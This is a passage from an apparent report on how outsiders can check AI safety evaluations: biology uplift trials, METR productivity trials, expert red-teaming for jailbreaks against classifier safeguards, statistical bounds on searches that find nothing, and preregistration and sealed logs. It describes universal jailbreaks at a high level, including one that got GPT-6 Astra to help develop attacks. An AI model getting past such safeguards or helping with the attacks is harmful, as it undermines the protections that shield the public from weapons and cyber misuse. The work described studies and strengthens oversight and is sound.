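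A second trial should cost less than the first because Active Site has already designed the tasks and published its analysis code. The METR post says most of the costs are fixed and adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there. But comparing models requires enough people using each one. Splitting the 77 people in the AI group between two models would have given each half even less statistical power than the original group had.

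If costs rose in proportion to the number of participants, the 630-person trial would cost $7.8 million. It would also need either four times the laboratory space or four consecutive eight-week rounds, which would take more than seven months. With more money, a checker could rent more laboratories and run the rounds at the same time, but the trial would still take eight weeks.

The METR post argues that skilled staff are scarcer than money, especially people who can manage operations. Someone has to get ethical approval, recruit and schedule 153 people, stock a laboratory and keep the groups apart, and few teams have done this with AI models. The claim is plausible, though the post also advertises jobs at Active Site. More funding can eventually produce such teams, but not in the few days or weeks that a company usually has between finishing a model and releasing it. The post therefore proposes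 trials about twice a year, separate from individual releases. It adds that this schedule works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after an unfavourable result, and a developer can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Who funded the trial also matters to someone who wants an independent check. One of the three funders was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the companies that supplied the models. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board, which authorized publication. Hong and colleagues say the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

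Researchers can save money by asking participants for written plans or computer work instead of laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 10 people from fields such as philosophy and English for written and multiple-choice tasks, and 47 with scientific training for longer computer tasks. Many universities could afford to repeat a study of that size. It measures whether novices can produce good answers with AI, but they might still be unable to do the work in a laboratory.

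The result of a very small trial can depend on a single person. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a trial that tested whether its Beam model helped novices plan the production of a dangerous virus more than the existing model Kimi K3 did. One participant in the Kimi group scored 56, about 85% of the group's combined score of 66. Reflection says that the study is not statistically significant, but concludes that neither model materially helps novices. The sample is too small to rule out such help, and repeating the trial with other people could give a very different comparison.

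### Repeating the trial with newer models

Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, according to the METR post. Participants with AI received two of them, GPT-5 for the last 12 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. They could use any model from the three companies and switch whenever they liked. Some hardly used AI, while the heaviest user went through 1.4 million tokens.

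The trial therefore measured the effect of access to the models three companies offered that summer. It can't confirm or refute a claim about a particular model, such as a developer's statement that its latest release gives novices no meaningful help. A strict repeat would need the same models, without their safety classifiers, introduced on the same schedule. Even if all three companies agreed to this, probably no one would spend $1.9 million to learn more about the models of 2025.

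A checker would more likely use current models, and the result might then differ because AI has improved. SecureBio and the research organization RAND went back to the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks to see what had gone wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focuses on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose materials and a method before starting the practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most lacked practical skill. However, many had also requested wrong materials, and the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination of materials and a method that could work. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

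Bad advice from the models may therefore explain part of the disappointing result, though we can't know how many of the people who used the wrong materials would have succeeded with the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and expect that new trials could show a larger benefit. Even if a 2026 trial did show a benefit, the 2025 result could still be correct for the models available then.

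### METR's two productivity trials

METR has tried to repeat one of its own uplift trials. The first trial ran from February to June 2025 and tested whether AI tools helped 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers chose tasks from their own projects and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. Randomizing by task lets researchers compare each developer's work with and without AI, which removes much of the variation between people.

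Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with an interval of 2% to 39%. METR began a second trial in August 2025 because the result had surprised many people and AI tools were improving quickly. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones contributed more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026).

| Trial and group | Change in time per task with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
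| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so neither result alone establishes that AI saved time. Still, something other than chance probably explains the gap between the returning developers' result and the first trial's. If the two estimates are independent and their errors are roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in forty.

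The tools had improved, and developers had more practice with them. But METR concluded that the trial gave an unreliable signal, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Among the participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer didn't finish any of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

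Randomization can't correct for tasks that developers never submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI makes no difference on seven of them and cuts the other three to half an hour each. This reduces the total from 20 hours to 15.5, a saving of 22.5%. If the developer holds back those three tasks, METR's trial will find no saving. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates.

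METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks the cut contributed to the problem, but that the main cause was developers' higher expectations of AI. The trial can't separate the two effects, because pay fell at the same time as AI improved. Some developers also worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken.

METR published the data, so outsiders could recompute the results. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speed-up across the whole sample, and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This fits METR's explanation, since developers had the most reason to hold those tasks back. But no re-analysis can recover the times for tasks missing from the data.

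METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) has since piloted a design in which nobody has to work without AI. It randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and everyone spent eight hours making the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. An outside checker could repeat this design more easily, because the task is fixed and participants have less reason to refuse. But it doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI, and a checker can repeat the trial only while both models remain available.

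### Which obstacles money removes

Other people who run uplift trials describe similar problems. In July and August 2025, a team led by RAND interviewed 16 practitioners about studies in fields including biology, cybersecurity and medicine. The studies had a median of 110 participants, so Active Site's was larger than most. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) quotes one practitioner's reply to reviewers who ask for results on another model: "It's not a static benchmark that you can just re-run." To test another model, the researchers would have to recruit new participants.

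Money can pay for those people and for better-suited participants, since researchers often settle for cheaper ones. One practitioner studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Higher pay might also bring back some of the developers who avoided METR's second trial, though those who expect AI to save them days of work might still refuse. If the trial's 800 tasks took two hours each on average, paying $150 an hour instead of $50 would have added about $160,000.

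People in the control group may use AI anyway, which contaminates the comparison. One practitioner contrasts this with drug trials, where participants who don't receive the drug probably can't get it elsewhere. Researchers with enough money can largely solve the problem by supplying restricted laptops, monitoring their use and keeping the groups apart. Active Site did this, and only four of the 76 people in its internet group reported any use of AI. Leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

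Deciding what the control group should represent is harder. As companies build AI into search engines and office software, an internet without AI becomes less like what people normally use. A checker can pay to recreate the internet access that Active Site's control group had in 2025. The comparison would then match the original, but it would be a weaker measure of how much a new model adds to what people already have.

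**Changing models.** Unannounced updates affect uplift trials too, especially those that last for weeks or months. One practitioner found that a supposedly unchanged model had started refusing more requests, and the earlier version was no longer available. If everyone in a trial gets the update at the same time, the comparison between the groups is still fair, but the result no longer describes a single model. Practitioners want providers to keep a fixed version available for the length of a study. A checker needs that version until the repeat is over, and can't buy this access without the developer's consent.

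**Changing users.** People are also getting better at using AI. A practitioner points out that even the same participants would perform differently six months later because they would be more familiar with it. Researchers can make two trials more comparable by measuring participants' skill, giving everyone the same training, as Active Site did for four hours, or recruiting only people with a certain level of experience. All of these steps are affordable. But novices in 2027 will probably have used AI at school or at work for longer than those in 2025. A checker could match the original sample better by selecting only people with little experience of AI, though such people will be an increasingly unusual group.

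Participants also know whether they have access to AI, and their expectations may affect how hard they try. Paying for more participants doesn't reduce this bias.

**Confidentiality.** Three of the 16 studies that the practitioners discussed were unlikely to be published, for commercial or security reasons. When developers do report a trial in a model card, they often omit basic facts. One practitioner could not tell from such reports whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or worked on an extensive plan. Paskov and colleagues suggest giving the full details to a restricted group of reviewers, and one practitioner says that contracts can secure the right to publish. Both require the developer's agreement, and an outside team that needs the developer's models is in a weak position to insist. A checker with $2 million and an experienced team could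 run a good trial of its own, but without those details it couldn't tell whether a different result contradicted the developer's.

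## Expert red-teaming

A checker who repeats an uplift trial can at least give the new participants the same task, but expert red-teaming has no fixed task because the experts choose their own approach. Some probe what a model knows, as the chemists who rated Mythos 5.1 did. Many others test a system's safeguards by looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past them. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one.

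### How an engagement runs

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes two approaches. In scenario-based probing, experts test whether a model can help with specified steps of an activity such as a crime. In goal-based probing, they explore how much the model can help them achieve a broad goal, such as making a lot of money. A full exercise can last several weeks, and AISI usually tests each scenario only once because the work takes so much human effort.

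Anthropic has recruited red-teamers through bounty programmes, including one run through HackerOne, which connects businesses with independent security researchers. OpenAI uses four private firms that have worked on many of its launches, and both companies work with AISI. These red-teamers are usually experts in attacking models and may know less about the harm they are looking for. None of the 22 practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reported working with experts from outside computer science to red-team language models.

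Testers often get more access than a real attacker would have. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave the private firms an interface that behaved like the product, and showed them the safety monitor's reasoning and how its classifiers labelled each message. AISI saw the exact wording of the policies too. This access helps testers find weaknesses quickly, so they probably need fewer hours than an outsider would.

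Records of effort are often rough. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates that participants in Anthropic's HackerOne programme spent 4,720 hours on the search, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate relies partly on self-reported hours, so it may be too high.

The public usually gets a short summary. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI covers AISI's test of the cyber safeguards in four sentences, which give the time and the outcome but not the number of testers. Developers need far more detail to fix a weakness, and OpenAI asks its private testers for the full record of each attack. Publishing those records would give attackers instructions, so an outside checker has to ask for them.

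### What counts as a finding

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of a later Anthropic bounty. Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models graded each answer against a list of criteria, and an answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. A method that worked on more than five of the eight questions counted as a "high-risk vulnerability". A threshold of four or seven questions would have produced a different count from the same attacks.

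A jailbreak can also make the model less capable. Two jailbreaks that Cunningham and colleagues tried on Claude Opus 4 cut its GPQA Diamond score from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. By contrast, an automated search at OpenAI found a jailbreak with which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% on a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 83.6% without it. Someone who counts both kinds of jailbreak will report more findings than someone who counts only those that preserve the model's capability.

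Anthropic wrote in 2026 that there was no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, and proposed a scale from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then, but it would score 0 today because every scanner detects it. A checker could therefore reproduce the model's behaviour exactly and still be right to give it a different rating.

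Developers and outsiders sometimes disagree about whether a jailbreak occurred. In June 2026, SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed a claimed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, which had gone on general release that week. Opus 4.8 answers some requests sent to Fable 5, so anyone who gets a worrying answer also has to find out which model wrote it.

### Why the search cannot be repeated

If a checker hires the original team, its members already know where the weaknesses were. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work, Davies (2025) describes a model that his team broke in about ten minutes with a public attack they already knew. If nobody on the team had known that attack, breaking the model might have taken hours.

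A different team has different skills and habits. Even if it is equally able, it may know techniques that became public after the original search.

Developers fix the weaknesses that red-teamers find, so by the time outsiders read about a jailbreak, the vulnerable version is usually no longer available. AISI tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds, and OpenAI improved the safeguards in response to each set of findings. Even the original testers can't always verify a fix. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but a configuration problem in the version it supplied prevented AISI from verifying the final fix.

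Cost is a smaller obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues report a search that took 1,700 hours. At $100 an hour, a search of that size would cost $170,000, less than a tenth of the price of the Active Site trial. But the checker would be paying for a new search, by different people, of a system that has probably changed.

### Findings and blank searches

Confirming a jailbreak takes much less skill than discovering it. A checker who has the attack record and the same version of the system can send the same messages and see whether they get past the safeguards again. Responses vary from run to run, so one failed replay is only weak evidence that the jailbreak doesn't work. If a jailbreak works on 30% of attempts, five replays will all fail about 17% of the time, but twenty will all fail less than once in a thousand.

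The version of the software being attacked matters as much here as the version of a question set does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's experts supervised GPT-6 Astra while it looked for unknown flaws in a widely used web browser. The model had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. Anyone who replayed the original attack on that version might have wrongly concluded that the model had failed.

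When red-teamers find no successful attack, an outside checker has nothing to replay. The checker can only ask who searched, for how long and with what access, and then work out what the lack of findings rules out.

Suppose a team would find flaws at a constant rate of *λ* per hour. The chance that it finds none in *T* hours is

P(no findings) = e^(−*λT*)

The chance of finding nothing in *T* hours is 5% when *λT* is about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20). At any higher rate *λ*, the team would have found something more than 95% of the time. A search of *T* hours that finds nothing therefore puts the rate below about 3/*T* per hour with 95% confidence.

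If a 40-hour search finds no flaws, the limit is 0.075 per hour, or one flaw every 13 hours. That is weak reassurance about a system that an attacker could work on for a month. In the 1,700-hour search of Anthropic's newest safeguards, nobody found a universal jailbreak that drew highly detailed answers to all the target questions, so the limit is one per 567 hours. This limit applies only to jailbreaks of that kind, since lesser weaknesses did not count.

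The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful when many people share the hours. The only universal jailbreak against one of Anthropic's earlier test systems took 100 hours to discover. If 85 people each spent 20 hours on a system with a similar weakness, they would spend a total of 1,700 hours, but perhaps none of them would get far enough to find it. This is easier to judge when a developer reports the hours per person as well as the total.

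### Why the bound does not carry over to other attackers

The rate *λ* depends on the team, its methods and the system it tests. If a more skilled team finds flaws *k* times as fast, the bound on its rate is 3*k*/*T*, and the less skilled team's failure to find any flaws gives no information about *k*.

In Anthropic's own tests, bounty participants sent 569,000 queries to a system with two stages of classifiers. They found five high-risk vulnerabilities but no jailbreak that answered all eight questions in nearly as much detail as an unprotected model. Applying the same formula to queries instead of hours gives a rate of such jailbreaks below one per 190,000 queries. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Even if that limit applied to those experts, a tool that sends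 100,000 queries a day would pass 190,000 in two days.

A new method of attack can also make an old bound useless. Cunningham and colleagues write that Anthropic's original classifiers showed promising robustness, but further testing uncovered two new classes of attack. Four of the resulting jailbreaks worked on all the target questions, and participants reported spending an average of 27 hours finding each one. Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. A search that found nothing last year may therefore have used weaker attacks than those available now.

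A red team's past record helps a checker interpret a report that the team found nothing. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, so suppose a checker is 90% sure that one exists. If a team that would find it 95% of the time reports nothing, the checker's confidence should fall to 31%. If the team would find it only 20% of the time, confidence should fall only to 88%. Developers seldom publish enough about their testers for a reader to tell which case applies.

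### Engagements from 2026

OpenAI's system cards and the paper by Cunningham and colleagues describe several engagements in enough detail to compare. A dash means they don't give the information.

| System tested | Who searched | Special access | Reported effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, cyber safeguards | AISI | – | Six hours to develop the attack | Universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious query OpenAI supplied |
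| GPT-5.6, cyber safeguards | AISI | Monitor's reasoning, policy wording, classifier labels | Several rounds; often only hours per jailbreak | Universal jailbreaks in every round |
| GPT-5.6, cyber and biology safeguards | Four private firms | Monitor's reasoning, classifier labels | More than a month | Findings that OpenAI says it dealt with before launch |
| GPT-6 Astra safeguards | Four private firms | Feedback on blocking at different stages | – | No jailbreak that met the criteria |
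| Anthropic's newest classifiers | Bounty participants | – | More than 1,700 hours | No universal jailbreak |

The six-hour figure for GPT-5.5 is a single observation. If AISI's experts find such jailbreaks at a constant rate, one discovery after six hours is consistent with an average time anywhere from 1.6 to 237 hours. A second team could take two hours or 30 without contradicting AISI. The existence of a jailbreak that worked on every query is much more certain than the time needed to find one, because OpenAI could check it by replaying the jailbreak.

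Larger differences in the time taken to break models are more informative, but less so than they look. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart. Davies describes what appears to be the same comparison, between the model that took ten minutes to break and one that took more than seven hours. If each time came from a single search, and both searches had the same constant chance of success per minute, one time would be at least 40 times the other in about one comparison in twenty. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". But AISI had other reasons to think the safeguards had improved, since developers had invested in separate classifiers and additional training.

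The time also applies only to the area the testers searched. On one model, Davies's team needed about five hours for requests about biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. If testers tried only weapons questions and found nothing, they would still know almost nothing about how easily that model helps with fraud.

Four experienced firms found no qualifying jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra, which is probably good news, but the result is hard to use because an outside checker can't calculate a bound without the missing hours, *T*. The comparison with GPT-5.6 is also uncertain because the criteria may have changed. OpenAI screened GPT-5.6 jailbreaks by whether they produced prohibited output on several examples, while a jailbreak of Astra also had to preserve the model's ability on relevant tasks.

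*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes a related kind of expert assessment in which the model itself searched for flaws. Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges on real software and devices, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several previously unknown flaws. Irregular reproduced one of them, in a widely used database system, on several versions, including the latest. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. If those seven were equally difficult and Astra had one attempt at each, its true success rate on such challenges could still be as high as 35%.

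A checker could confirm Astra's successes from the saved attacks, but repeating the whole assessment will get harder. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the affected organizations, which will presumably fix them. The challenges would then be harder on up-to-date software, and a tester who used the old versions would have to make sure the model had not learned about the flaws from published reports.

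### Whether red teams agree

No published study seems to have given several red teams the same unchanged system and counted how many of their findings overlapped. The closest evidence comes from different groups that red-teamed related versions of a system, and it suggests that one group often finds what another misses.

The private firms spent more than a month on GPT-5.6, and AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every round. OpenAI doesn't say whether the firms had found any of the same ones. On GPT-6 Astra, the firms found nothing that met the criteria, while OpenAI's own searches found additional jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks. OpenAI's searchers could see the model's reasoning and the company's internal policies, and may have tested an earlier version, so the different results don't show that they were better at finding jailbreaks.

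Bounties give better figures because they record how much effort participants made, though the counts are small. Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to one Anthropic system, and two in 226,000 queries to another with a newer type of classifier. The rate per query was about half as high for the newer system, but if the two were equally weak, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to the newer one about one time in four. Another group of participants could easily have found a higher rate on the newer system.

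A study of agreement could also estimate how many flaws neither team has found. Suppose one team finds ten flaws and another finds eight, with four on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's ten, which suggests that it finds about 40% of all the flaws. If its eight flaws are 40% of the total, there are about 20. The teams have found 14 between them, so about six remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many of the marked ones turn up in a second catch.

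Estimating the total number of flaws from the overlap between two teams' lists usually gives too low a figure, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. The method also requires the teams to work separately on the same version, before any repairs. Developers understandably want to fix each weakness as soon as they hear of it, but they could keep a copy of the unrepaired version for the other team to test.

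### Replaying old findings on new models

Developers do repeat one part of red-teaming, regression testing, in which they replay attacks from earlier engagements on a new model to check that the old weaknesses have not returned. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the aim is to ensure that safeguards still cover every jailbreak from previous testing periods. The attacks form a fixed list, so an outside checker who had them could re-run the test almost as easily as a question set.

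OpenAI found no material regressions on GPT-6 Astra. On a benchmark of software exploitation, neither previously reported jailbreaks nor systematic variations on established attacks produced any qualifying attacks. Testing variations matters because an old attack can fail for a trivial reason, such as wording that suited the earlier model. In the same round of testing, OpenAI also searched for new techniques and found the additional jailbreaks mentioned above. The regression result was still correct for known attacks, but the test could not have found the new ones.

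Scores on old attacks also exaggerate progress between models. Suppose two models are equally robust, each resisting a random 90% of all possible attacks. A tester collects attacks that beat the older model and replays them on both. The older model resists none of them, because the tester chose attacks that beat it, while the newer one resists 90%.

A similar problem probably affects OpenAI's published comparison. OpenAI tested models, without their outer safeguards, on attacks designed to beat earlier GPT models. On high-risk biology requests, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 5.8% of the attacks and GPT-6 Astra resisted 97.3%. OpenAI acknowledges that older models are expected to score low. Half the attacks came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, which helps to show that Astra had not simply learned to recognize its training attacks. But that program had also targeted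 earlier models, so the comparison still favours Astra. A fairer comparison would give red-teamers the same number of hours to look for new attacks on each model.

Developers' statements about repairs are regression results, because they report whether known attacks still work. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5's final safeguards blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its external red-teaming campaigns. A checker with those attacks and the final version could confirm this in a day or so, but that wouldn't show how long an expert would need to find the next jailbreak.

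### Measurement or discovery

Critics argue that red-teaming is too unstructured to count as measurement. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) says the field has no consensus on scope, structure or assessment criteria, and warns that some exercises may be more for show than for reducing risk. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), on comparing attack success rates, states a similar objection in its title. The practitioners in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* add that whether an output is harmful depends on law, language and culture, so two careful judges may disagree about the same transcript.

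Defenders of red-teaming can reply that its purpose is to find problems. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* itself gives a working definition of it as structured testing to identify flaws. A developer that learns of a universal jailbreak can repair it whether or not the people who found it were a representative sample of attackers. Strict rules might even make the search worse, because experts would have less freedom to follow unexpected leads.

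The reply is convincing when experts find a jailbreak, but not when they find none. A developer that cites the lack of a qualifying jailbreak in deciding that a model is safe enough to release is treating the search as a measurement of how hard the system is to break, so the objections about effort, skill and criteria apply in full.

Developers could make blank searches more informative, without scripting them, by leaving some known weaknesses in the test version and not telling the searchers. If a team found nine out of ten of these, its failure to find anything else would be some evidence that the safeguards work. If it found only one, that failure would be better evidence of the team's limits than of the safeguards' strength. The planted weaknesses would have to be about as hard to find as real ones, which is difficult to arrange, and the developer would have to remove them before release.

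## Safeguards built in before the result is known

Uplift trials and red-team searches usually happen once, so an outsider who doubts the result can't simply rerun them. The people running such a test can make its result easier to trust by giving up, in advance, their chances to influence it. Medical researchers have long done this, and Active Site used many of their methods in its trial of novices in a biology laboratory.

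### Active Site's precautions

Before the participants started work, Active Site registered the trial on AsPredicted, a website that keeps dated copies of research plans. The registration named completing all three core tasks as the one main outcome. Without a registration, a team can measure many things and present the most striking one as its original question. Active Site also compared its groups on four separate tasks, for all participants and for those who attended nearly every session, which made eight comparisons. If AI made no difference and the comparisons were independent, at least one would favour AI with P below 0.05 about a third of the time. The comparisons overlap, so the true figure is lower, but a reader still needs to know which outcome the team chose in advance.

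The team filed a second document, the statistical analysis plan, after the trial had begun but before unblinding, when the analysts learned who had used AI. It also wrote its analysis code before unblinding. Analysts who already know the groups can try several tests, or several rules for excluding people, and keep whichever gives the answer they prefer. The plan also lets readers identify analyses that were added later. One of these is the combined analysis that suggested a 1.4-fold benefit, which Hong and colleagues label as a later addition.

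An independent statistician assigned participants to groups with a program whose code is public. The program took its starting numbers from the Randomness Beacon, a NIST service that publishes a new random number every minute. Active Site registered in advance which minutes' numbers it would use. Nobody could know those numbers beforehand, and anyone with the list of participants can rerun the program and check that it produces the same groups.

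This prevents a team from redrawing the groups until it likes them. A team that drew 20 random allocations and kept the one with the most able AI group would typically start with an imbalance of about 1.9 standard deviations in that group's favour. The team also has to fix the order of the participant list before the random number appears, because reordering the names has the same effect as a new draw. The statistician loaded the finished allocation directly into the study's database, which hid it from the staff.

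Participants knew whether they had AI, and so did two coordinators, but the other staff and the analysts did not. Each participant submitted samples under a secret code. The coordinators, whom Hong and colleagues call "sample couriers", collected the samples and took no part in the design, grading or analysis. The team then mixed samples from both groups into batches, so that graders couldn't tell which group a sample came from by when it arrived. A grader who expected AI to help therefore couldn't favour the AI group, for example by repeating a borderline measurement. Machines took most of the measurements, which also left less room for favouritism, but staff still had to verify the DNA and RNA results that participants submitted.

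A committee of three decided which participants had attended enough to be included in the analysis of full attenders. It worked from attendance logs and task completion times without knowing which group each participant was in, and it did not judge whether anyone had succeeded at a task. A session counted towards the usual minimum of 35 only if the participant stayed for at least 3 hours and 36 minutes of its four hours. Borderline cases mattered because AI's benefit on the cell task was statistically significant only among full attenders. Someone who knew the groups could perhaps have removed that result by ruling differently on a handful of people. Hong and colleagues describe the committee as independent, but their acknowledgements also list one of its members among the SecureBio staff who helped with the study's design and operations.

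### Changes that a reader can see

Registration doesn't force a team to keep to its plan, but it helps readers see where the team departed from it. Active Site made several changes before unblinding:

| What changed | Original | Revised | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting accuracy needed to move on to later tasks | Within 5% | Within 10%, or ten days of attempts | Day 2 |
| DNA yield in the assembly task | 5 micrograms | 1 microgram | Before anyone submitted a sample |
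| Virus concentration that counted as success | 100 billion copies per millilitre | 20 billion | After the study |
| Main statistical test | Two-proportion z-test | Fisher's exact test | In the analysis plan |

The team cut the virus threshold to a fifth after the last session, which makes this change look the most worrying. The people who made the decision didn't know which samples came from which group, so they couldn't have chosen a threshold to favour either one. Hong and colleagues explain that participants had received only small volumes of the DNA they needed, and that the new threshold matched what the laboratory's own staff could achieve.

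The comparison between the groups is therefore still fair, but both groups' success rates on the virus task would have been the same or lower under the original standard. This matters when using the rates to judge how hard the task is for a novice.

Changing the statistical test did not affect the conclusion. The original test would have given a P value of about 0.64 instead of 0.759. The team switched tests because there were too few successes for the original to be reliable, which suggests that they had already seen the combined count for both groups.

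None of these precautions removes the influence of funders. Two funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, had seats on the ten-member advisory board. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design, but their seats gave them a say in whether the result was published. Public registration offers some protection, because an unpublished trial still leaves a dated entry that people can ask about, but some registries let researchers keep their entries private. Hong and colleagues also thank staff at six AI companies, including the three whose models they tested, for help with design and operations.

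### Guidelines for later trials

In May 2026, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, set out 33 guidelines under five principles. Four of the principles cover whether a trial measures the right thing, whether AI caused the difference, whether the result applies elsewhere and whether the statistics support it. The fifth, on transparency, repeatability and verification, has four levels:

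1. Researchers disclose which safeguards they used and how.
2. They deposit their data, code and materials where others can get them.
3. An independent party confirms that the materials are complete, that the registration came before the data, and that the code produces the reported numbers.
4. Independent teams repeat the original analysis, try other reasonable analyses of the same data, or run a new study with new participants.

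Kelly and colleagues want researchers to make stronger claims only when their work reaches the higher levels. Active Site has published its registration, analysis plan and code, which meets the first level and part of the second. An outsider could do much of the checking at the third level without recruiting anyone.

Passing one fourth-level check is a poor predictor of passing the others. Kelly and colleagues cite large studies of the social and behavioural sciences in which 74% of re-analyses reached the same qualitative conclusion as the original, but only 34% closely matched its numbers. When researchers ran new studies, the effects were typically less than half the size of the originals. Success on one kind of check was almost uncorrelated with success on another. A successful re-analysis of an uplift trial is therefore weak evidence about what a second trial would find.

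Some of the guidelines are stricter than Active Site's practice. Kelly and colleagues recommend a P value below 0.005 for new causal claims, which makes false alarms a tenth as common as at the usual threshold of 0.05. Under Active Site's planning assumptions, a two-sided test at the stricter threshold would need about 140 people per group instead of 75. The guidelines also ask teams that have to change a success measure during a study to report the results under both versions, and to disclose any support from companies whose products they are testing, including free access to models. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves studies, and Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that smaller teams may find them hard to afford.

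They also warn that a transparent study with serious flaws "transparently produces the wrong answer". Active Site's trial had a milder problem, low statistical power, which disclosure could not make up for.

Researchers also register some trials of AI outside safety research. *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* is a public analysis plan for a trial of Google's AI tutor in schools in Lucknow, India.

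To make fixed model versions practical, the practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed would also like developers to label every version of a model and of the system around it, including prompts and safety filters. Researchers could use a stored version in a secure environment, so the developer would not have to release it publicly. A single research team can't make these changes without developers, but only one of the 16 practitioners worked for an AI company.

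The practitioners also propose task libraries that a group of organizations would build and fund together. One practitioner suggests asking experts and decision-makers, before a trial starts, how well each task represents the real activity and what a given result would mean. A developer that had accepted a task as a good proxy for weapons work would then find it harder to call the task unrealistic after a bad result. A shared library would also let later teams give the same tasks to new participants, though a leak would spoil the tasks.

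### What transfers to red-teaming and long agent tasks

Red-teamers can't specify the steps of their search in advance, but they and the developer can agree beforehand on the model version, the scope of the search, the number of hours and what counts as a finding. Dated copies of OpenAI's jailbreak criteria, for example, would show whether the criteria changed between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra and, if so, whether OpenAI changed them before or after the search.

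Accurate records of the hours spent matter most when a search finds nothing. For uplift trials, Kelly and colleagues recommend automatically recording start and finish times, active and idle time, and the number of queries to the AI. The same records would suit red-teaming. They could have replaced the rough estimate of hours for Anthropic's HackerOne bounty, although software would miss the time people spend thinking away from the keyboard.

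With long agent tasks, a developer can run several batches of attempts in private and publish the one it prefers. Suppose a model breaks into a simulated network in 30% of attempts, and its developer wants to report that it rarely succeeds. A batch of ten attempts has about a 15% chance of including at most one success. If the developer runs five batches, the chance of getting at least one such batch rises to about 55%. Registering the number of attempts in advance prevents this selective reporting, as long as outsiders can tell whether the developer ran any unregistered attempts.

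A sealed log can help show what happened during the registered attempts. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes unpredictably if anyone alters a single character. The tester's software computes a new fingerprint for each entry from that entry and the previous fingerprint:

*hᵢ* = H(*hᵢ*₋₁, *entryᵢ*)

The software sends the latest fingerprint to an outsider at regular intervals. If the tester later changes or deletes an earlier entry, the log will no longer match the fingerprints the outsider holds. The outsider doesn't have to see the log, which is useful when it contains dangerous biology or working cyberattacks. But the fingerprints can't reveal entries that were false from the start, or attempts made on another computer that kept no log.

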